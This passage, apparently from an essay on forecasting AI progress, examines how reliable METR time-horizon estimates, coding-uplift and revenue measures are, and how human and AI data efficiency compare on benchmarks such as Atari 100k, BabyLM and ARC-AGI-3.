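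Ajeya Cotra, who knew the measure very well and now works at METR, made a similar mistake. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. Cotra noted that the new model could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

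Cotra's new forecast for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours. AI Productivity quotes Cotra's warning that at this length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". A month-long software project usually consists of many smaller jobs, and AI agents can do several at once. METR doesn't count such a project as one long task. Under its rules, solving a thousand one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Tasks that take a person 100 hours and can't be divided up are hard to find, and paying people to do them is expensive.

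### How much the estimates can move

Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR's set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. By February, the best models had nearly saturated the set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

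Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only five tasks were in the 16-hour range. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or between eight months and a year of progress at the rates METR measured since 2023 and since 2024. METR now warns beside its graph: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

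The choice of statistical method adds to the uncertainty. METR tried several reasonable changes to the calculation, and most lowered the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12 hours |
| Cap every human time at eight hours | 10–11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
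| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The third row is odd because the model's horizon gets shorter when it is given credit for tasks it had failed. This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there force the fit towards a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. An AI that stopped making careless mistakes could therefore change the answer to a question about 50% horizons from yes to no, even though its 80% horizon would rise.

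The result in the last row is mostly due to a handful of public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Because there are so few long tasks, a model that happens to be good at one kind can gain hours in its measured time horizon.

Changing the tasks has a similar effect. When METR moved from its original task set to version 1.1, the measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4, although the models hadn't changed. A question asking whether the horizon would reach three hours could have resolved yes on the day METR updated its spreadsheet, if the question didn't name a version of the task set.

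Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. This is a good reason to ask how fast horizons will grow, but equal growth on the graph may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

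When the best measured horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR staff member informally polled colleagues about the end of 2026. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that a question about the horizon would resolve unambiguously. Assuming METR was still reporting something like its current measure, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. Ten or twelve people answered each question, so these figures are rough.

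That condition can make a forecast differ considerably from what the forecaster believes about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing 16 hours, and that METR has a 50% chance of publishing a usable figure if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The question then resolves with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, and the chance of a yes, given that it resolves, is 0.40 / 0.58 = 69%. Both results are almost exactly the staff's averages, but the 69% is lower than the forecaster's 80% because the measure is most likely to fail when AI does best.

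Even the result for Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether the horizon has exceeded 16 hours, because "at least 16" includes exactly 16 and the confidence interval starts at 8.5 hours. A question writer could avoid this ambiguity by stating whether the point estimate or the lower end of the interval counts, and how to treat a figure that METR gives only as a minimum.

On November 20, 2026, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's researchers asked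 them to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone resolving a question about the end of 2026 must now decide whether time horizons measured on the new tasks are the same quantity that forecasters were asked about in January.

Horizons for companies' everyday work seem to be much shorter than those on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may be extrapolation error. But ordinary work is messier than a self-contained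 task with an automatic grader, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

### The length at which AI overtakes people

You can't tell from a 50% horizon of 16 hours whether AI is better than people at 16-hour tasks, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the two directly. It fits the same kind of curve to the success rates of METR's human participants and finds the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. The AI succeeds more often than the people on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

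The people's 50% horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But the people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the two curves cross at about 4.5 hours. By this measure, AI's horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's.

Let b be the AI's slope and h its 50% horizon in minutes, and let b′ and h′ be the same for people. The slopes here are per doubling of task length, which makes them β × ln 2. The curves cross at the length t for which

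log₂ t = (b × log₂ h − b′ × log₂ h′) / (b − b′).

For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 and b is 0.40. For the human participants, h′ is 98 and b′ is 0.38. The numerator is 0.756 and the denominator is 0.02, so log₂ t is about 38 and t is about 240 billion minutes. The essay's figure, calculated with unrounded slopes, is 444 billion minutes, or roughly 845,000 years.

The answer is so large because the two slopes are almost equal, and the formula divides by the difference between them. If the AI's slope were 0.41 instead of 0.40, the curves would cross at a task length nearly a thousand times shorter. If it were 0.38, they would never cross. At the crossing point of 444 billion minutes, both curves predict about one success in 200,000 attempts, on tasks too long for anyone to set.

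METR has never given its participants' success rates much weight, because the pay gave them little reason to persist with long tasks. The essay therefore tries a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22% and their performance on one-minute tasks is unchanged. This lowers the human slope to about 0.25 and the crossing point for Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

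So if better-paid people did a little more than twice as well on the longest tasks, the AI's "human-level horizon" would shrink by a factor of 12 billion. I doubt any question should depend on a number like that, and the essay cautions against reading much into the 444 billion. It treats the projected date when AI will beat people at every task length as more reliable. That date moves only from September 2 to December 28, 2026 under the stronger baseline. But both dates come from fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed time, and the essay acknowledges that its evidence for that shape is sensitive to which models it includes.

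Choosing one task length in advance and comparing success rates there would be safer. At 16 hours, the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives 33%, which is higher than the 22% of METR's participants but lower than the hypothetical 50%. The result still depends on who the people are and how they are paid, but the gap is measured in percentage points, and paying more people to attempt 16-hour tasks would reduce the uncertainty.

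### Measuring speed-up and revenue instead

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict when AI would reach its Automated Coder milestone, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite horizon does, and two of the group's forecasters had chosen horizons seven doublings apart. In its summer 2026 update, the group instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

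An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group's simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If today's uplift is u, the target is U, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, to reach the target. The group's full model puts the target at 32, which would add less than four months. An error in the target therefore changes the forecast much less than it does with time horizons.

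Nobody knows today's uplift. An earlier METR experiment estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR believes this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait is 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

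A new study design gives every participant AI. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A resolver could use a result like this, but it covers one task and compares one AI with another. To get Fable 5's uplift over no AI, you would have to multiply the 1.8 by Opus 4.6's uplift over no AI, which the pilot did not measure.

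Uplift for a whole company is harder still to check from outside. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy includes a milestone of this kind, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the policy and METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. METR's interval is too wide for the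 published evidence to settle which of them is right.

The AI Futures Project's third method uses revenue, which is easier to observe. The group found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also guesses how much revenue a company would have when it developed an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins, and how much computing power a company reserves for its own research. A company that kept its best model for internal use might automate all its coding without increasing its revenue.

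Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. But he guessed the parameters for all three, including the level of each that would count as reaching that milestone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had chosen the inputs.

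## What counts as data when humans and AI are compared

Time horizons and coding uplift describe what a trained AI can do. Other milestones are about how much experience an AI needs to get there. A forecaster might ask, for example, when AI will learn from nearly as little data as people do. The natural measure compares the data that each needs to reach the same level of performance:

data gap = log₁₀(AI's data / human's data)

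A gap of 0 means that the human and the AI need the same amount of data, and each additional point means the AI needs ten times as much relative to the human. The gap is negative if the AI needs less than the human. Calculating it requires deciding what counts as data on each side and what counts as the same performance.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had 50,000 to 500,000 times as much language as the person, a gap of 4.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

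Counting only language leaves out everything else that people see, touch and hear. Patel estimates that a count including the senses would be in the tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the human count is 10 to 100 billion, the gap between humans and AI falls to between 2 orders of magnitude (10 trillion against 100 billion) and 4 (100 trillion against 10 billion).

| Human data | AI data | Data gap | What the count assumes |
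|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million words by adulthood | 10–100 trillion tokens | 4.7 to 5.7 | Only language matters, and a word equals a token |
| 10–100 billion tokens by adulthood, senses included | 10–100 trillion tokens | 2 to 4 | The senses supply roughly 26–260 tokens a second, each worth as much as a token of text |
| 2,400 trillion bits from the eyes by age 12 | 160 trillion bits of text | −1.2 | A bit from the eye is worth as much as a bit of text |

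The last row uses bits because there is no standard way to convert what a person sees into tokens. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Both eyes see much the same scene, so suppose they send 12 million bits a second between them for the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning 12. If the AI reads 40 trillion tokens that carry four bits each, the child has received 15 times as much information. Anyone who counts human vision should also count the images and videos in the AI's training data, which all three rows leave out.

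Even the number of words a child encounters is uncertain. Children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Over 18 years, that would be 22 to 216 million words, which puts Patel's figure near the top of the range, although reading would add to the total. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words by adolescence, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives 100 million to 1 billion by age 13. Switching between the last two ranges changes the data gap by one point. *Reading Without a Reader* treats all such comparisons as rough illustrations, partly because web text is so unlike speech addressed to a child.

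### Equal performance at what?

Patel's data totals are for learners with different abilities. A leading model can write working software and answer medical questions in dozens of languages, which few 18-year-olds can do, but an 18-year-old can learn to cook in a stranger's kitchen. Properly measuring the gap in how much data they need would require finding the smallest amount from which an AI could match the 18-year-old, and developers had little reason to look for it while text was plentiful.

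The gap seems much smaller for basic grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares models on tests such as BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Much of the models' learning happens with under 10 million words, an amount many children hear by age three. But models trained on 10 million and 50 million words failed in similar ways at forming questions.

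The analysis counts about 90% on BLiMP as high performance, though it notes that the combined human score of 96% may be a better baseline. If a model needs ten times as much data to gain the last six percentage points, using the higher threshold widens the data gap between humans and models by an order of magnitude.

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting the next word. So a question that required only human-level prediction would compare people with a much smaller training run than those in Patel's totals.

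### Do humans have an unfair head start?

Many people argue that most of the data gap comes from an unfair comparison. A neural network usually starts from random numbers, while an adult who tries a new game already knows about objects, gravity and what keys are for. This knowledge comes partly from evolution and partly from childhood.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. The researchers made a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess, and gave players no instructions. Forty people needed about 3,000 action inputs on average. The researchers then redrew the same game with meaningless textures, and another forty people needed about 6,500. A program that learned by trial and error needed about 4 million for each version.

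The gap was 3.1 with the familiar pictures and 2.8 without them. Hiding the pictures' meaning made people twice as slow but reduced the gap by only about a tenth.

Dubey and colleagues also built a larger game and hid more of its familiar cues. When players could no longer recognise objects, tell platforms from empty space, or rely on similar things looking alike, the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to 20. If the number of inputs rose by the same factor of 11, this knowledge accounts for about one point of the data gap. The true effect might be larger, because many players gave up before finishing, and those who stayed still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left. Nobody could measure the effect on AI, because the larger game was too hard for the learning programs of the time.

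The AI had a little built-in knowledge as well. It used a convolutional network, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. When the researchers made similar things look different, the AI needed nearly twice as many inputs.

Patel replies that evolution can't have given people the equivalent of a trained model, because the genome is too small. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome's 3 billion letters, at two bits each, actually come to about 750 megabytes, which strengthens the argument. This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit a large store of facts, but a genome could still hold good rules for learning, which may take up very little space. A programmer can make a network convolutional in a few lines of code, and the network can then need far fewer examples. Patel accepts that evolution probably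 found good settings and goals for the brain's learning.

Both Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes point to people who are blind or deaf as evidence against the sensory count. Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he calls the calculation controversial. If that figure is right, a person blind from birth receives less than 1% of Patel's 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the gap rises back to at least 4 to 6. Yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind.

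The intelligence of blind people is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on a huge volume of visual data, though vision can still matter for tasks such as driving. Blind people also learn by touching things and from other people's responses, and a gigabyte of that experience may be far more useful than a gigabyte of web text.

Whether to correct for the human head start depends on the purpose of the comparison. Scientists who want to compare learning methods should give both learners similar starting knowledge, as far as they can. A company deciding whether to train an AI or a new employee has no reason to correct for it, because the employee will already have that knowledge when hired.

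### How much data a bigger network would save

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Patel guesses that a leading AI model has about 5 trillion parameters. Bigger models need less data to reach the same performance, so if a synapse roughly equals a parameter, size might explain part of the gap. But Patel argues that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

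The argument uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from more than 400 training runs.

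Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, making the model 1% larger therefore means using about 1% less data. The larger model lowers A/N^α by about α%, while the lost data raises B/D^β by about β%. At the best size for the budget, which researchers call compute-optimal, the two effects cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This means that A/N^α is β/α times as large as B/D^β, and the loss above E is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, A/N^α falls to zero. The smaller amount of data D′ that then gives the same loss must satisfy

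B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β,

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The published exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a saving of a factor of 8.5, or 0.9 points of the data gap. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. The exponent of 0.3527 for both terms in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives the same factor. With the corrected numbers, a model with 20 times as many parameters, about the size of the brain by Patel's estimate, would need about a quarter as much data.

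Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of these three sets, but if both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousandfold.

The derivation also assumes that the model was originally compute-optimal. Many models are much smaller than that because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. For such a model, Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents give a saving of about 160-fold, or 2.2 points. Patel's figures for leading models, 10 to 100 trillion tokens and 5 trillion parameters, imply only 2 to 20 tokens per parameter. The saving is about sevenfold at 20 tokens per parameter and less than threefold at 2.

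A third assumption is that the formula still works for enormous models with very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, some of which had far higher losses than other runs with similar computing budgets. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to larger computing budgets, and an infinite model is the extreme case of that extrapolation.

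Kim and colleagues tested how best to train models when data is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They used only 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has had. With the usual training method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted the quirks of its small training set. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values fixed this, and loss then fell steadily as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, the researchers estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well.

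Better training can save data that model size alone wouldn't, but a 5.17-fold saving is only 0.7 orders of magnitude. For language, the gap is 4.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude, and neither model size nor these training improvements come close to explaining it.

Network size could explain more of the gap in driving. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Nobody has shown that driving follows a similar formula, but if it does, a small network with N parameters can't get its loss below E + A/N^α, however much data it gets. If a human driver does better than that minimum, the data gap is infinite because no amount of data would let the network match the driver. A bigger computer would then help more than another billion miles of driving data.

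### Three meanings of sample efficiency

People use "sample efficiency" for at least three different quantities. Suppose an accounting firm compares a trainee with an AI. The AI has read 20 trillion tokens, and the trainee has read 200 million words. To learn to prepare a new kind of tax return, the AI needs 100,000 finished examples and the trainee needs 100. Once both can prepare the return, each needs five of a client's old returns to copy that client's layout.

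| Quantity | AI | Trainee | Data gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data since the start of training, or since birth | 20 trillion tokens | 200 million words | 5 |
| Extra data for one new skill | 100,000 returns | 100 returns | 3 |
| Examples needed within one session | 5 returns | 5 returns | 0 |

The answer to "Will AI be as sample-efficient as humans?" differs by row. Within a session, a model learns from the material in its context without changing its parameters. A good model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation once, and tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure this kind of learning. But unless somebody stores the examples, the AI will need to see them again next year, when the trainee will still remember the client's layout.

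Patel's best argument is that AI models need much more extra data than people do to learn a new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. The model has already read trillions of tokens by then, so a lack of general knowledge can't explain the difference.

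However, companies may buy more data than a model needs. A company that will sell a skill to millions of customers has good reason to pay for extra examples that make the model only slightly more reliable. Kim and colleagues found that 4 billion tokens of mathematical text with better training improved an existing model more than 73 billion tokens did with the usual method. The model therefore needed far less data for that skill than the usual method suggests.

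Patel also mentions GRPO, a popular training method in which a model attempts the same task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the attempts that score best. If the AI makes 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and a student tries each of 1,000 tasks twice, the gap is 1 order of magnitude when you count tasks and 3.7 orders of magnitude when you count attempts.

Frank's study of early vocabulary supports the idea that people get better at learning in a way that some models don't. Frank fitted a curve to parents' reports of which words 1,841 young children could say. In this curve, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If every hour of experience counted equally, κ would be 1. The estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds that a child says the word multiply by 2.7 when the child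 gets 10% older.

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a single trip to the zoo. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed around 1, so their learning didn't speed up as the children's did.

If the same is true of larger models, a comparison in early childhood would understate the gap for skills that people learn later. But Frank's models were tiny by current standards and learned only by standard training on text. And the children's curve reflects growing control of speech as well as growing knowledge of words.

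When human and AI drivers are compared, the result depends heavily on whether the human's earlier experience counts as data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, after roughly 93,000 waking hours of life. By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, or 6.7 million hours if they averaged 30 miles an hour. If Waymo trained on all of those miles and on another 2 billion simulated ones at the same average speed, its training data would total about 73 million hours. That is about 3.7 million times the teenager's practice, but about 790 times the teenager's total if earlier waking hours count.

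| AI's experience | Gap if only driving practice counts | Gap if the teenager's whole life counts |
|---|---|---|
| Real miles only | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Real and simulated miles | 6.6 | 2.9 |

Patel puts the gap at 3 to 4 or more orders of magnitude, even counting the teenager's earlier life. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software, which would give a gap of 3.6 orders of magnitude at the same speed. Outsiders don't know how many of these miles the companies used for training, and neither company was trying to match a new driver with as little data as possible.

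Byrnes argues that the teenager's earlier life doesn't explain the difference. If it did, somebody could take an existing learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. No program can do this. The size of the resulting network might explain why nobody sells such a car, but a laboratory could run a network too big for a car's computer in a data centre. Cost is a better explanation, since nobody may yet have been willing to pay for so much training without knowing whether it would work.

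### Repeated text, self-play and imagined experience

The size of a model's training data depends on whether repeated and rephrased text counts. Suppose a developer trains a model four times on 1 trillion tokens of real text and once on 2 trillion tokens that another program wrote by rephrasing it. The developer could report 1 trillion tokens of real data or 6 trillion tokens of training. Compared with 200 million words for a person, the gap is about 3.7 or 4.5 orders of magnitude.

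*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) defines a third count, "effective tokens", as the amount of fresh, real text that would give the same performance if the model trained on it only once. This is a good measure of how much a training method gets out of limited data, but a bad measure of the AI's data when calculating the data gap. If a better method raised the effective tokens from 4 trillion to 5 trillion, the gap would appear to grow, even though the AI had learned more from the same text.

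It is better to count unique real text when the question is how much data AI needs. The human count should then leave out repetition too, but Patel's 2,000 words an hour includes repeats, such as a bedtime story a child has heard fifty times.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that training on rephrased text lowers loss even below the estimated limit for averaging the predictions of many models trained only on the original text. But if the model that rephrased the text was trained on 20 trillion tokens, some of the knowledge in those tokens may pass to the new model. A rule that ignored this would let a developer shrink the data gap by having a large model write a textbook for a small one. Human textbooks also condense other people's experience, so a consistent rule would trace the sources for both humans and models or for neither.

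In games, AI can produce its own experience by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from about 18 years' worth of human games, then played for the equivalent of roughly 13,300 years. That is 4.1 orders of magnitude more experience than a professional who has played for 10,000 hours if self-play counts, and 1.2 if only the human games do. AlphaStar also trained on each moment of self-play twice, and counting both passes would add 0.3 to the larger figure.

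Other programs learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of real play on each. The two hours don't include the time it spent planning with its learned model of the game or reusing old experience, which it did many times.

Byrnes thinks that comparisons with people should include simulated practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero, his example, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Suppose a later program needed only 100 real games to work out the rules and played the rest in its own simulation. Counting only the real games would shrink the gap by 5.6 orders of magnitude, but Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how the program learns. People also practice in their heads, but this takes up some of their waking hours, since someone replaying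 a chess game mentally isn't taking in much else. A computer can run thousands of simulated games at once.

A company that pays for every hour a robot spends in a real warehouse would count the real hours, because simulated practice requires only computing. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI learns as people do would want counts of both real and simulated hours, since a program could cut its real practice a thousandfold without practicing less overall.

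## Tests that measure how fast humans and AI learn

Patel's totals compare a whole childhood with a whole training run, neither of which was designed as a test. A few tests control the learner's experience. Some fix the amount of experience and measure performance, while others fix the task and count how much experience the learner uses.

### Two hours of Atari

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues limited learning programs to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, a test researchers call Atari 100k. Each decision lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the programs get 1 hour 51 minutes of play per game. The limit suits a comparison with people, because in DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours before setting the human score.

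Researchers put the games on a common scale with the human-normalised score:

(AI's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

A normalised score of 0% matches a program that presses buttons at random, and 100% matches the human tester. In *Breakout*, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earned 30.5. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which earned 414.1 points, a normalised score of 1,432%.

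Researchers usually combine the results from all 26 games by taking a mean or a median. The table gives both for Kaiser and colleagues' program (SimPLe), EfficientZero, its successor EfficientZero V2, and BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

| Program | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% |
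| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% |

On Atari 100k, BBF's mean score reached human level but its median score did not. BBF is also ahead of EfficientZero on one of these averages and behind it on the other. A question about "human-level play on Atari 100k" could therefore resolve either way for BBF unless its writer specified which average to use.

Neither the mean nor the median is a safe default. *Breakout* alone adds 55 points to EfficientZero's mean, which would be 145% without it. The median doesn't reflect how badly a program does on its worst games. EfficientZero beat the human on 14 of the 26 games, and its median would be the same if it had scored zero on the other 12. It scored only 0.1% on *Private Eye*. A question writer who wants a program that can learn most games should require it to beat the human on a minimum number of them, such as 20 of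 the 26.

Unlike the human tester, these programs had no experience of anything before their two hours. That makes the test harder for the AI than for the person, at least if simulated practice doesn't count.

### A child's supply of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. The organisers then test the model's grammar and other abilities. They chose 100 million because it is roughly the number of words a child has encountered by the age of 13. That figure is the bottom of the range in *Once Upon a Time*, so a model trained on the full 100 million words has probably been given no more than a 13-year-old has encountered.

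The organisers' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) reports that the first year's winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. That result depended on the choice of tests. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, got about 86% on the grammar test BLiMP after reading 100 million words, but only about 58% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world on which guessing earns 50%. A child learns much of what EWoK covers by looking at things and handling them, which a model that only reads text can't do. The question "Will an AI match people after training on only as many words as a child encounters?" could therefore have different answers for the two tests.

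At first, the rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it. In the 2025 round, the organisers allowed no more than ten passes through the text, or 1 billion words in total. They also added a track in which a small model learns from a larger model's feedback. New architectures and training objectives tended to do best that year, and the top entries in both text-only tracks beat the organisers' own models. A forecasting question should probably exclude the feedback track, because the larger model may have been trained on far more words than any child encounters.

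### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 holds the task fixed and measures how much experience a player needs to learn it. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. Each game has at least six levels on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

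For each level the AI finishes, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

A score of 100% means that the AI used exactly as many actions as the human baseline. Since actions are the experience being counted, the score also gives a data gap:

| AI's actions on a level that takes a human 20 | Level score | Data gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1% | 1 |

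The last row can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human's actions on a level. The official scores therefore can't distinguish an AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person from one that needs a million times as many.

The squaring is meant to penalise programs that try moves until something works. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes how StochasticGoose, which won an early contest, learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen. It used 255,964 actions to finish 18 levels, or about 14,000 per level. The sixth level of one preview game takes about 50 actions.

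Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. An AI that matches the human on the first five levels but never finishes the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. An AI that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Because the score combines how far the AI gets with how efficiently it plays, nobody can work out the data gap from the total alone.

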